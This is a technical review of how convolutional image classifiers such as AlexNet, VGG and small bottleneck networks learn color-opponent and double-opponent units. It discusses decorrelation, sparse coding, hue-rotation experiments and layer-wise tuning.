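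The near-even split between color and luminance kernels is harder to interpret. If the axes are a plain rotation of RGB, a kernel with a random color direction would lie within 45 degrees of the color plane 71% of the time (the sine of 45 degrees). The observed share is only about half, so training seems to have moved kernels toward light and dark. But AlexNet's division into two streams of 48 kernels, one mostly for color and one mostly achromatic, would produce an even split on its own. Rafegas and colleagues counted 40% of kernels as color kernels in VGG-M, which has no such division, but they used a different index, and the two tests differ too much to show whether training or the division caused the split.

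Deeper units responded only weakly to Flachot and Gegenfurtner's colored disks, but Flachot adds that in the last convolutional layer, the response to colored disks rose markedly relative to the response to gray ones. Plain disks may be poor stimuli for those units, and gray disks may be even worse.

### Color and achromatic kernels in separate streams

Krizhevsky and colleagues had noticed the specialization of AlexNet's streams by looking at the kernels. Flachot and Gegenfurtner measured it in all 35 networks. The specialization was significantly greater than chance in 32 of them and nearly perfect in many. At a 5% significance threshold, about 2 of the 35 would be expected to reach significance by chance.

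Networks with more segregation were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. Flachot takes this as a sign that separating the two kinds of information makes it easier to learn to recognize objects. The evidence for that is weak, because the correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy, and accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across the 35 networks. Training runs that happened to go slightly better might also have separated their kernels more cleanly, without the separation improving accuracy.

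Voss and colleagues show in *Branch Specialization* that the division seen in AlexNet also appears in other architectures if their first few layers are split into two branches. It appears when networks are trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, as well as on ImageNet. They also built a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialized in fine black-and-white patterns, another in medium-sized, mostly black-and-white patterns, and the other two in medium and coarse color patterns.

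They also found signs of this division in InceptionV1, which has no branches at that depth. They took the absolute values of the weights between its first two convolutional layers, so that excitation and inhibition counted alike, and used singular value decomposition to find which groups of first-layer units tend to connect to which groups of second-layer units. The largest factor separated color units from black-and-white ones, both in a version trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The second factor appeared to be the fineness of the pattern. An ordinary network therefore contains two loosely connected groups of units even without branches, and splitting the architecture lets each group occupy its own branch. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) explains the role of gradient descent in this process more formally.

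The segregation supports one part of the efficient-coding picture, that the light–dark axis is separate from the color plane, but gives no evidence about which hues the color kernels oppose. Decorrelation alone does not imply the segregation, because uncorrelated signals can still carry related information. Ruderman and colleagues point out that an object's border often produces large changes along all three axes at once. These changes are uncorrelated only because their directions are unpredictable.

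### Premises that a classifier need not satisfy

The second premise describes a system short of capacity, but a classifier's first layer usually isn't. InceptionV1's first layer outputs 64 numbers for every 2-by-2 block of pixels, which holds 12. AlexNet's outputs 96 for every 48 input numbers. The units have no noise to overcome, and because a ReLU has no upper limit, they don't need to use their output range efficiently. Training also doesn't reward keeping enough information to reconstruct the photograph, so a classifier can discard anything the labels don't require, including a whole color axis.

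First layers nevertheless come out partly decorrelated. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how sensitive a whole layer is to each principal component of small image patches:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)², summed over the layer's K kernels,

where wₖ is a kernel and uᵢ is a component. They call the list of these values the energy profile. For the classifier VGG11, profiles from different random starting weights correlated at 0.97 or higher, and they had almost nothing in common with the profiles of the starting weights. The trained layers had approximately whitened their input, which means removing correlations and evening out the variances. In the raw pixels, the correlation between positions 10 pixels apart was above 0.5. In the output of the learned first layers it was around 0.2.

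Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss count against the idea that the first layer learns to whiten because whitening helps recognition. In one, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Deep networks did about as well as they did with a trained first layer. In the other, they trained networks on random labels, so no feature could help with recognition. The energy profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels.

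Their own explanation is the way gradient descent works. For a simplified network with one layer of linear kernels, and labels uncorrelated with any single component, they derive the sensitivity after t training steps. Apart from a constant factor and the influence of the starting weights, it is

eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − η λᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ,

where λᵢ² is the variance of the photographs along component i and η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Putting in the variances from the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives:

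| Training steps | Light–dark | Orange–azure | Green–magenta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 2.24 | 3.89 |

Networks first learn differences between light and dark, the strongest signal. Color signals are weaker, so the network learns them later and needs larger weights to get the same use out of them. In the limit, sensitivity is proportional to 1/λᵢ, which is exactly whitening, but real networks stop before reaching it. With the number of steps fitted to each network, the formula's sensitivity profile correlated at about 0.9 or higher with those of trained nonlinear networks, including ones trained on ImageNet.

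A decorrelated first layer can therefore emerge without any pressure to compress. Its presence does not show that the network needs an efficient code or that opponent units make the network more accurate.

The energy profile also doesn't determine which colors single units oppose, because it stays the same if the kernels are replaced by a rotated mixture of one another. For example, the principal components, rescaled to equal variance, have the same profile as the red, green and blue units from the earlier table. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) get a little closer to an answer in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, where they show mathematically that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the weights with those of the data. But if the trained weights keep their usual initial bell-shaped spread, alignment only stretches the cloud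 of kernels along one of the two hue axes. That would produce clusters at the two ends of the longer axis. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found clusters on both axes, so something beyond variances and correlations seems to be involved.

### From decorrelation to sparse coding

Sparse coding may explain which colors first-layer units oppose, because it uses information that decorrelation ignores. It looks for a set of basic colors from which any color can be rebuilt using only a few. Suppose the two color axes have been rescaled to equal variance and four strong colors are equally common, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Units along the two axes have uncorrelated outputs, and so do units turned by 45 degrees, so decorrelation does not favor either set. The first set describes each color with one active unit at strength 2, while the turned set needs two units at strength 1.41 each, for a total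 of 2.83. Sparse coding favors the first set because its total is lower.

The difference matters only if colors have such favored directions. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, found that they do. They simulated cone responses for 503 calibrated photographs, more than 225 million pixels, leaving out pictures with man-made objects, whose colors might reflect human preferences. Principal components gave the same three axes that Ruderman and colleagues had found. After the axes were rescaled to equal variance, strong colors were much more common than in a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the extremes are and is zero for a bell curve, was 4.3 and 27.0 on the two color axes and −0.6 on the light–dark axis. The extremes also reached further in some directions than in the opposite ones.

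Belsten and colleagues then fitted a model that represents each color x by basic colors aᵢ in amounts sᵢ that can't be negative. It minimizes

½ |x − Σ sᵢ aᵢ|² + λ Σ sᵢ,

where the first term is the error and the second is the total amount used, weighted by a constant λ that has nothing to do with the variances above. With six basic colors, the model settled on red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. With five it had red, yellow-green and blue, plus black and white, and with seven or eight it subdivided the six further. They compared the six with two alternatives, one along the principal axes and one built on teal, lime, orange and purple. The learned set had both a smaller error and a smaller total. Turning its hues by any angle also made it worse.

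The learned pairs aren't exact opposites, since the line from red to green doesn't pass through gray. But the model hardly ever uses red and green together to represent a color, because using both would raise the total amount without improving the fit. This depends on the units interacting until they reach the best trade-off between fit and total amount. When Belsten and colleagues instead computed each amount as a weighted sum followed by rectification, as a first-layer unit with a ReLU does, red and green both responded to some colors. A classifier's first layer could therefore learn weights along these four hues, but it couldn't make them exclude each other in this way.

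The study concerns human color vision, so its results may not apply to classifiers. Its inputs are cone signals rather than RGB values, and it treats each pixel separately, so it doesn't cover edges or center-surround kernels. The number of basic colors is also a choice. Belsten and colleagues note that earlier models fitted to whole patches produced color-opponent units, but not along these four hues. Fitting the same model to ImageNet's RGB pixels would be an easy test of whether the same hues appear there.

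An older experiment suggests that the preference for two axes may be limited to linear layers. Independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, had typically given two main color axes when applied directly to cone signals from natural scenes. In *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, Kellner and Wachtler (2013) first passed the signals through center-surround filters and split each result into a positive and a negative part, as the retina does. The learned units then had color preferences spread much more evenly over color space. A first layer followed by ReLUs does something similar to its input. Consistent with this, Rafegas and Vanrell's *Color Representation in CNNs* reports that, in a trained classifier, units that represent single-color regions sample the hue circle more widely beyond the first layer.

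### Do the opposed colors follow the RGB channels?

The rival explanation is that the opposed colors simply reflect the format of the image file. Harris and colleagues expected this, predicting that opposed colors would line up with the extremes of RGB. The pairs that Rafegas and Vanrell typically found in VGG-M (red and cyan, blue and yellow, magenta and green) seem to support this prediction, because they are the six fully saturated corners of the RGB cube, each paired with the corner opposite it.

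Opposite colors always have opposite effects on a linear unit, so finding complementary pairs doesn't support either explanation. The relevant evidence is which hues the kernels prefer.

The RGB explanation predicts three axes on the hue circle, red–cyan (0 degrees), yellow–blue (60 degrees) and green–magenta (120 degrees). The explanation based on ImageNet's principal components predicts two, orange–azure (about 30 degrees) and green–magenta (about 120 degrees). They differ on whether the other kernels gather along the orange–azure axis or along the red–cyan and yellow–blue axes.

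Flachot and Gegenfurtner's two axes support the principal components, and their measurement is better for this purpose because they took the hue directly from the weights. It isn't conclusive, though, because two broad clusters 60 degrees apart merge into one halfway between them if each has a standard deviation of more than about 30 degrees, and Flachot describes the distribution as broad.

The VGG-M pairs conflict with this less than they appear to. They come from the photographs that excite each unit most, so they also depend on which saturated colors are common in ImageNet. If each hue is given the nearest of six color names, orange falls exactly on the border between red and yellow, and azure on the border between cyan and blue, so an orange–azure unit could be put in either the red–cyan or the blue–yellow group. The pairs also match the uncorrelated set of red, green and blue units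 in the earlier table, so even three clean axes through the corners of the RGB cube wouldn't show that the network had failed to decorrelate its input.

Separating the explanations requires an intervention, such as rotating the hues of all the training photographs by a fixed angle without changing the channels, or supplying the same photographs in different channels, like those of the CIELAB color space. A 90-degree rotation would not help, because it would only swap the two principal color axes. After a 30-degree rotation, the preferred hues should cluster at yellow–blue and at an axis from pinkish red to bluish green if the statistical explanation is right, and stay where they were if the RGB explanation is right.

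## How training, data and architecture produce opponent units

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare trained 2,490 small networks across nine settings, two of which were a hue rotation and a change of input channels. They mainly asked whether a network's width and depth determine how many opponent units it learns, and in which layers.

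### A narrow second layer

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, designed their network as a simple model of the visual system. Its first two convolutional layers represent the retina. The first has 32 channels. The second, the bottleneck, has 1 to 32 and also represents the optic nerve, which limits how many signals can leave the eye. Zero to four more convolutional layers of 32 channels each represent the visual cortex, and two fully connected layers classify the image into one of ten classes. All kernels are 9 by 9 pixels with a stride of 1, so a bottleneck unit has a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels.

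Lindsey and colleagues trained these networks on grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With 32 channels in the second layer, most of its units responded to edges of a particular orientation. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, the second layer had center-surround units instead, and oriented units appeared one layer later. They measured orientation selectivity as the ratio of a unit's response to a bar at its best orientation to its response to a perpendicular bar, which is 1 for a perfectly round receptive field. When the second layer had one channel, the average ratio was 1.56 in that layer and 3.05 in the next. Filters made of random noise averaged 1.97.

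Center-surround fields seem to arise because the narrow layer has few outputs, rather than few kinds of unit. They still appeared when Lindsey and colleagues let every position in that layer learn its own weights, which allows many kinds of unit but few outputs. Adding noise to the images and penalizing activity, without narrowing the layer, left the fields oriented.

Adding layers after the bottleneck had a separate effect, bringing its units closer to computing a weighted sum of the pixels. With one channel and four further layers, a linear function of the image explained about 90% of the variance in the bottleneck's output. With few layers after it, the bottleneck was less linear and kept less information about the image, but the object classes were easier to separate using its output. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a shallow network has to start extracting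 useful features at once, while a deep one can pass the image on for later layers to process.

### The same networks in color

Harris and colleagues gave this network three input channels and varied its bottleneck (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels) and the number of further convolutional layers (zero to four). They trained each of the 30 combinations ten times in eight settings, for 300 networks per setting, and three times in a ninth setting on ImageNet, for 90 networks. They also had to add a small penalty on large weights and randomly shift and flip the training images to match the accuracy that Lindsey and colleagues had reached on gray images.

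A CIFAR-10 color image contains 3,072 numbers. A one-channel bottleneck outputs 1,024 numbers and a two-channel bottleneck outputs 2,048, so both have to discard some information. A four-channel bottleneck outputs 4,096 numbers, more than the input, so it is narrow only compared with the layers around it.

In tests with uniform hues and gray gratings, nearly all units in one-channel bottlenecks were hue-opponent, and the vast majority were spatially opponent. Most hue-opponent units were also spatially opponent, so the counts of "double-opponent" units follow the same pattern, although that label doesn't match the physiologists' definition. In the layer after a narrow bottleneck, most units were neither hue-opponent nor spatially opponent, but opponency returned one layer later. With wide bottlenecks, the proportions were about the same in all these layers.

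The figure for the narrowest bottleneck is based on few units. With one channel, the ten networks have ten bottleneck units at each depth, or 50 across all five depths, compared with 1,600 with 32 channels.

The number of later layers also changed the pattern. The last convolutional layer had fewer opponent units than the others, and the second-to-last had more, wherever those layers were. In the 2019 workshop version of the study, Harris and colleagues concluded that the arrangement depends more on a layer's distance from the output than on its distance from the input. This complicates the claim that the bottleneck causes the arrangement, because in a network with one convolutional layer after the bottleneck, the bottleneck is also the second-to-last convolutional layer. Either its width or its position could then raise its share of opponent units. The bottleneck's effect is clearest when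 the depth stays fixed and only the width changes.

### Why the next layer looks non-opponent

Harris and colleagues suggest that the layer after a narrow bottleneck preserves the bottleneck's opponent code and adds units that are tuned to color without being opponent. A simpler explanation for the narrowest networks is that some of these added units are opponent but were mislabeled. Harris and colleagues labeled units by their outputs after the ReLU, which hide inhibition in any unit whose output for black is already zero.

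Suppose the single bottleneck channel outputs 1 for black, 2 for uniform green and 0 for uniform magenta, so it is opponent. Away from the image's borders, the only input a unit in the next layer receives from a uniform color is the channel's output times the sum of the unit's weights, assumed here to be 1.

| Bias of the next-layer unit | Black | Green | Magenta | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | hue-opponent |
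| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | non-opponent |

Before the ReLU, green raises the sum and magenta lowers it by the same amount in both units, which differ only in their bias. In a one-channel network whose bottleneck is opponent in hue, a next-layer unit that responds to uniform hues can be non-opponent only if its output for black is zero. The loss of hue opponency after a one-channel bottleneck therefore shows that many next-layer units output zero for black, but it doesn't show that they have stopped comparing colors. With more channels, the next layer can combine several color signals, so this argument is no longer conclusive.

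### Green against magenta

Harris and colleagues also recorded the hue that excited each unit most and the hue that inhibited it most. Before training, each was nearly always one of the six saturated corners of the RGB cube (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta). Training made green and magenta more common and the other four less common, and green against magenta became the main opponent axis. Some bottleneck units also came to respond most to hues between orange and red, or between cyan and blue.

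The six colors result from the test as much as from the networks. The test hues are fully saturated, so one channel is always at its maximum, one is at zero, and only the third varies. A linear unit's response changes linearly with that third channel, so it is highest at one end of the channel's range. Every linear unit therefore peaks at one of the six colors. For example, weights of (1, 0.2, −1) point toward orange, but the unit's response is 1 to red, 1.1 to orange and 1.2 to yellow, so its measured peak is yellow.

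Peaks at the extremes of RGB are thus good evidence that a unit is close to linear, but they give little information about the exact direction of its weights. A unit whose peak lies clearly between two of the six colors must be non-linear.

This makes the results easier to reconcile with the two axes, orange–azure and green–magenta, that Flachot and Gegenfurtner found in AlexNet. Training made green, magenta, orange-red and cyan-blue more common in the small networks, and these hues lie at or near the ends of the same axes. A linear unit on the orange–azure axis would show up in this test as red, yellow, cyan or blue, which may partly explain why green against magenta stands out.

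Bottleneck width and network depth affected the color code differently. Harris and colleagues call bottlenecks narrow if they have 1 to 4 channels and wide if they have 8 to 32. They call networks shallow if they have zero or one further layer and deep if they have three or four.

- Narrow networks had simple units whose most exciting and most inhibiting hues were extremes of RGB. Most opponent bottleneck units in these networks were channel-opponent, meaning that they set the red, green and blue inputs against one another.
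- Deep networks, above all the narrow ones, had more units that blue excited and that yellow, red or green inhibited.
- Wide networks had the units that responded broadly to orange-red or to cyan-blue. Units that green excited and red or magenta inhibited appeared only in wide, shallow networks.

The rate at which the bottleneck layer's summed response changes with hue also fits this account. In narrow, deep networks, this rate followed nearly straight lines between the six colors, so the response was at most quadratic in hue. In wide, shallow networks, the curve was much more complicated. Units in the layer after the bottleneck responded to a wider range of hues than those in the bottleneck, especially in narrow networks. Harris and colleagues take this as a sign that an efficient color code in one layer lets the next one respond to quite specific hues.

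The effect of depth matches what Lindsey and colleagues found in gray images, and *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) reports a related effect in a different network. Slapik trained small classifiers with two, three, four or five layers on color images from CIFAR-10, with ten copies at each depth. First-layer units in the two-layer networks responded strongly to fewer images and were more specific to one class than those in the deeper networks. One selective unit preferred a red square on a blue background and responded more to airplanes than to birds. A less selective unit preferred a green line above a pink line and responded similarly to both classes. Slapik didn't measure opponency, so the study supports the claim about depth and simple features but not the one about channel-opponent units.

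### Is the opponency learned?

Random weights often have mixed signs, so a network could have opponent units before any training. To check this, Harris and colleagues ran their tests on untrained networks. They found no units that were opponent in hue or space. Most units were non-opponent, and the width of the bottleneck made little difference. They concluded that all of the opponency in their trained networks was learned.

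That conclusion is too strong for this control. Networks usually start with biases of zero. If these networks did, a black image would produce zero in every unit of every layer, and because no output can fall below zero, no unit would count as opponent whatever the weights were. Harris later ran the same kind of test on untrained networks with normalized inputs in the doctoral thesis *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* (Harris, 2022), and roughly 30% to 40% of the units counted as opponent.

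To avoid starting with a silent network, Harris and colleagues ran a second control with random weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, matching the mean and variance of a trained network's weights at the same depth. Some units were opponent, so these simple statistics explain part of the effect. But the separation between the bottleneck and the next layer did not appear, and many units were unresponsive, which was rare in trained networks. The arrangement across layers therefore depends on structure that training puts into the weights, beyond their mean and variance.

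They also trained networks on gray images, and these had spatially opponent units in about the same places as the color networks. Lindsey and colleagues had already found center-surround and oriented units in gray-trained networks, so this shows that the automatic test detects spatial structure that people had identified by eye.

### Rotating the hues and changing the channels

Harris and colleagues shifted the hue of every training image by 90 degrees but kept the RGB input format. If the format alone determined which colors the units oppose, green and magenta should have remained the most common hues.

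The preferred hues moved with the images. A 90-degree shift turns green into azure and magenta into orange. Neither azure nor orange is one of the six extreme colors, and the most common preferred hues in the retrained networks were the extremes nearest to them. The separate group of units that preferred orange-red shifted its preference by the full 90 degrees, to green. Harris and colleagues conclude that hue-tuned units get their tuning from image statistics, not from the color space.

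A 90-degree rotation only swaps the two main color axes of photographs, but the swap is visible here because green–magenta was much more common than the other axis at the start. Where the orange-red group lands is less informative than it looks, because green is also an extreme of RGB, where a linear unit could peak anyway. The shift also changes the pattern of light and dark as well as the hues, so it isn't a pure rotation of color space. For example, it turns yellow (1, 1, 0) into a bluish green (0, 1, 0.5), which has a lower channel total.

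The CIELAB experiment changed how the images' colors were encoded, but not the colors themselves. CIELAB describes a color by its lightness and its positions on a green–red axis and a blue–yellow axis, so two of the three input channels are already opponent. A unit could be opponent in hue just by passing on one of these channels. The share of opponent units in each layer was nearly the same as with RGB, so their distribution across layers is not specific to RGB input.

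The preferred hues changed somewhat. Most units in the CIELAB networks responded most strongly, in one direction or the other, to green or blue, whereas the RGB networks had favored green and magenta. The groups at orange-red and cyan-blue appeared with both formats. Together, the two experiments suggest that the images determine the non-linear units' hues and which of the extreme colors become common, while the input channels determine where a linear unit can peak. Neither explanation from the previous section is sufficient by itself.

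### Opponency needs reliable color

In another setting, Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the input images, so an orange might appear orange, lime or violet. Spatial opponency survived, but the vast majority of hue-opponent units disappeared. Accuracy was generally lower than with normal color and sometimes lower than with gray images.

Decorrelation alone does not easily explain this result. In the example covariance matrix from the previous section, shuffling would give every pair of channels the same average correlation of 0.87. The light–dark axis would keep its variance of 2.73, and the two color axes would still have a total variance of 0.27, now split equally. An efficient code for the shuffled images would therefore need color units as much as before, but without preferred hues. The networks learned hardly any color units, which suggests that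 hue-opponent units appear because a given hue helps to identify a class.

Chowers and Weiss, however, found that first layers partly whiten their input even when the labels are random. Both findings can hold, because Chowers and Weiss measured the total sensitivity of a first layer, while Harris and colleagues used a particular test to count units in later layers. That test also misses units that respond only to edges between colors, and shuffled images still contain such edges.

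Networks trained on photographs from the Street View House Numbers collection gave a similar result without any artificial change. Digits can be any color, so color is little help in identifying them. These networks had many spatially opponent units but few hue-opponent ones, and a narrow bottleneck increased the number of hue-opponent units only slightly. The largest networks were over 90% accurate, so poor training can't explain why they had so few hue-opponent units. The pictures are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 and have the same number of classes, which makes the comparison fairly clean, although the two sets differ in much more than the usefulness of color.

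*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) also found that color selectivity differs with the training data. It measures each unit's color selectivity from the images that excite the unit most, then averages over all units in an ordinary network trained on each of several datasets. Building hue-shifted copies of the units into the network improved accuracy even when the copies extended to late layers, but only on the datasets with high selectivity.

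Harris and colleagues tried to remove spatial opponency by cutting each image into square tiles and rearranging them, but this worked less well. Spatial opponency in the bottleneck layer fell only moderately, and hue opponency fell by about as much. Each tile keeps its edges and textures, so the method mostly destroys structure larger than a tile. The similar drops suggest that the two kinds of opponency depend on each other, but the experiment can't show how.

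### Larger images and a modern classifier

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so Harris and colleagues also used ImageNet and a collection of scenes in six classes, both at 128 by 128 pixels, to see whether the results hold for larger images.

| Training images | Classes | Hue-opponent units in the bottleneck layer | Different roles for successive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | nearly all at width 1 | clear with narrow bottlenecks |
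| House numbers | 10 | few, slightly more at narrow widths | weak for hue |
| Scenes | 6 | many, in a pattern like that of CIFAR-10 | only at width 1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | fewer than CIFAR-10, falling quickly as width grows | partial, at the narrowest widths |

The ImageNet networks were only 5% to 20% accurate, so their units may be a poor guide to those of a network that has learned the task. The scene networks were up to 80% accurate and had far more opponent units. However, the two layers after the bottleneck had the same share of opponent units at almost every width. The scene set has few classes and the networks fitted it well, so it isn't possible to tell which of these differences made opponent units more common.

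In the 2022 thesis, Harris ran a better test by placing the same two-layer front end, with 7 by 7 kernels, before ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and training the combined network on full ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The 18 networks, three at each bottleneck width, reached about 74% to 75% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, networks with a one-channel bottleneck had no hue-opponent units in either the bottleneck or the first layer of the ResNet. With most of the wider bottlenecks, about half the units were hue-opponent. The one-channel units counted as luminance-opponent, meaning that they responded more strongly to some uniform grays than to mid-gray and less strongly to others. Harris notes that any unit whose response rises or falls steadily with gray level passes this test, so it mainly identifies units that are close to linear in brightness.

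Harris's explanation is that ImageNet contains such a broad range of colors that a single channel is better used for lightness. The light–dark axis accounts for about 90% of the variance in ImageNet's pixels, which supports this explanation. The CIFAR-10 units may also have responded less to color than the label "hue-opponent" implies. Because the test has no tolerance, it counts a unit with weights of (1, 1, −0.1) as hue-opponent, although such a unit responds mostly to brightness. A small change in one weight per unit could therefore reduce the share of hue-opponent units from nearly 100% to zero.

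The one-channel networks could still use color. When Harris synthesized images that these networks would classify confidently as fruit, the strawberries came out red and the lemons yellow. A non-opponent channel can respond differently to different hues.

The thesis also gives a reason to doubt that networks learn opponent units because the units improve performance. In the 2020 study, Harris and colleagues speculated that opponent units might help a network generalize because they are a more efficient code, and the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks did have a two-channel bottleneck. But in the ResNet-50 networks, bottlenecks of fewer than four channels slightly lowered accuracy, and narrow bottlenecks made the networks somewhat easier to fool with images altered to cause errors.

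### Magnification

In another experiment in the thesis, Harris built a CIFAR-10 classifier with several parallel groups of early units. Some groups received the whole picture, and others received crops of its center, enlarged up to four times the original size. Each group had its own weights, so it could adapt to its magnification. In networks with seven magnifications, hue-opponent units were more than twice as common at the center of the picture as at the edge, where their share was the same as in an ordinary network.

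Networks whose units could learn different weights at every position, but without any enlargement, had about the same share of opponent units everywhere. Untrained networks also showed no difference between center and edge. The extra opponent units therefore depend on both training and magnification, not just on a unit's position in the picture. Harris suggests that enlarging a picture changes the patterns a small kernel receives, so the groups effectively train on different data. The result was the same when the inputs were simulated responses of the eye's three cone types instead of RGB values.

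### Training without labels

None of these experiments shows that opponent units require labels or a bottleneck, and contrastive learning uses neither. It trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) derives what a network with a single convolutional layer should learn from this training, and tests the prediction on networks with 256 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels.

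The theory uses decorrelated color channels, again approximately one gray and two color-opponent. The trained kernels were smooth waves, each sensitive to only one of these channels. If the stripes of a kernel in one of the color-opponent channels balance, the kernel is double-opponent in the same way as filter C, and the test with uniform hues and gray gratings would miss it.

The image alterations used in contrastive learning can also make color unreliable, much as channel shuffling does. Training usually involves randomly changing the colors of each copy of an image and sometimes converting it to gray, and the network learns to ignore whatever differs between copies. According to *Planckian Jitter* (2022), these changes have "color-crippling effects", and altering the colors differently gives better results on datasets where color matters.

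## How color and spatial tuning combine across layers

Early opponent units respond to simple arrangements of color. Later layers use these units' outputs to recognize objects such as lemons and fire trucks, which have a typical shape and color. Researchers often call color and shape "entangled" in these layers, but they use the word in at least three ways, each of which needs a different test.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

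"Entangled" sometimes describes a single filter that doesn't factor into one spatial pattern times one color direction. Of filters A to E, only E is entangled in this sense. Singular value decomposition determines whether a first-layer kernel factors this way.

Deeper units have no weights on the image, so the test has to use their responses. An experimenter can present several patterns in several colors and record the pre-activation for each combination, relative to a baseline. If the unit factors, its responses to one color are a fixed multiple of its responses to any other. Here are the responses of C and E when a color fills the left half of the field, the right half or both, and any remaining half is black:

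| Filter and color | Color on the left | Color on the right | Color on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, blue | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C, yellow | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| E, blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E, yellow | 0 | −1 | −1 |

C's yellow row is its blue row times −1, but no multiplier turns E's blue row into its yellow row, so E is not separable. A ReLU in an earlier layer can also make a deep unit inseparable, even if every filter that feeds it is separable.

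Other authors mean that a unit needs both a particular color and a particular shape, as a detector of ripe lemons would. Testing this takes four stimuli: the right shape in the right color, the color without the shape, the shape in gray, and a plain gray field. C factors perfectly, but it still needs both color and shape, since it gives 2 to a blue/yellow edge and 0 to uniform blue, a white/black edge, and plain gray. E doesn't factor, but either color or shape is enough, since it gives 1 to uniform blue and 1 to a white/black edge.

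The arrangement of colors in a whole layer's outputs can also change with shape. To test for this, an experimenter presents a set of colors on one shape, records the outputs of all the layer's units for each color, and computes the distance between the outputs for every pair of colors. Repeating the procedure with another shape gives a second list of distances. A strong correlation between the two lists means that the colors keep the same arrangement on both shapes, while a weak one means that shape affects which colors produce similar outputs.

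### Single-opponent units first, then double-opponent ones

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) applied their recoloring test, which starts from the photograph patch that excites a unit most, to the convolutional layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In the first layer of the VGG networks, most color units were single-opponent and preferred one hue across their whole receptive field. Double-opponent units made up a large share in the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of the VGG networks.

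Flachot concludes that receptive field size makes the difference and puts the threshold at a width of around 10 pixels. AlexNet's first kernels are 11 pixels wide. By the receptive field formula from the first section, the first four layers of a VGG network cover 3, 5, 10 and 14 pixels. Depth can't be the deciding factor, because AlexNet's first layer has no layers before it and the fourth VGG layer has three. The threshold is only approximate, since InceptionV1 has color-contrast units in its first layer, where the kernels are 7 by 7 pixels.

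VGG's first layer could contain double-opponent units, since a 3-by-3 kernel can fit filter C's layout. Presumably, though, such units would rarely respond, because the color of a photograph seldom changes much within three pixels. AlexNet's first-layer kernels are large enough to span a color border in a photograph.

The study's "double-opponent" label appears to rest on how many hues a unit prefers and where it prefers them. A strict definition also requires a weak response to uniform color. The sum of filters B and C responds half as strongly to uniform blue as to a blue/yellow edge, yet it could get the same label as C. The shift toward units that compare colors across space is clear, but some of these units may also respond to uniform color.

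Tuning became more varied in the deeper layers. Some units preferred as many as three hues, each in its own part of the patch. Others, described in an earlier section, preferred two roughly opposite hues within the same segment. Neither type fits the single-opponent or double-opponent category well, because physiologists define those categories with simple fields and edges, and these units may need a recognizable object to respond.

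### Preferred hues and color sensitivity in the deepest layers

The early units of each network preferred a wide range of hues. With depth, the preferred hues gradually narrowed to the blue-orange axis, the stronger of the two main color axes in ImageNet's photographs. The first-layer units of the 35 AlexNets had clustered on both axes.

The narrowing could come from the colors in the photographs or from which colors are useful for classification. If most objects in ImageNet are brownish or appear against sky or water, the patches that excite deep units most will tend to be orange or blue, and the test would start from those colors. But the test also applies every other hue to the same patch, so it could still have detected a unit that preferred green. The result held in all three networks, which share a training set, so their agreement can't separate the two explanations either.

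In all three networks, the response to color peaked in the last convolutional layer (the fifth, thirteenth or sixteenth, depending on the network). This seems to contradict Rafegas and colleagues' finding that the share of color-selective units in VGG-M halved with depth. However, the VGG-M index is computed from an average of many patches, which tends toward a blurred gray in deep layers, where the objects vary in position and color. The measurement in the three networks recolors a single patch, which keeps the object sharp, so a unit that depends on both the object and its color shows the full effect of a color change.

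### Wrong colors and missing colors

Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found that units usually responded less to a segment in a non-preferred hue than to the same segment in gray. Opponency predicts this for hues on the far side of the color circle from the preferred one, because gray leaves an opponent unit at its neutral point and those hues push it below that point.

The networks' accuracy followed a similar pattern. It was lowest for images whose hue was about 90 degrees from the original, even lower than for gray versions of the same images. The effect was especially strong for images that excited color-sensitive units. Flachot notes that people also take longer to recognize scenes in the wrong colors than in gray.

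A minimum at 90 degrees is surprising for a network of simple opponent units. A linear unit's response falls as the cosine of the hue angle, so a hue 90 degrees away should have the same effect as gray, and the worst hue should be the opposite one, at 180 degrees. Units that prefer two opposite hues may explain the minimum. If a unit prefers orange and, less strongly, blue, it still responds when a half turn of the hue circle changes an orange object to blue, but not when a quarter turn changes it to green or magenta. The narrowing of preferred hues to the blue–orange axis would strengthen this effect, but Flachot and Gegenfurtner's results don't test the explanation directly.

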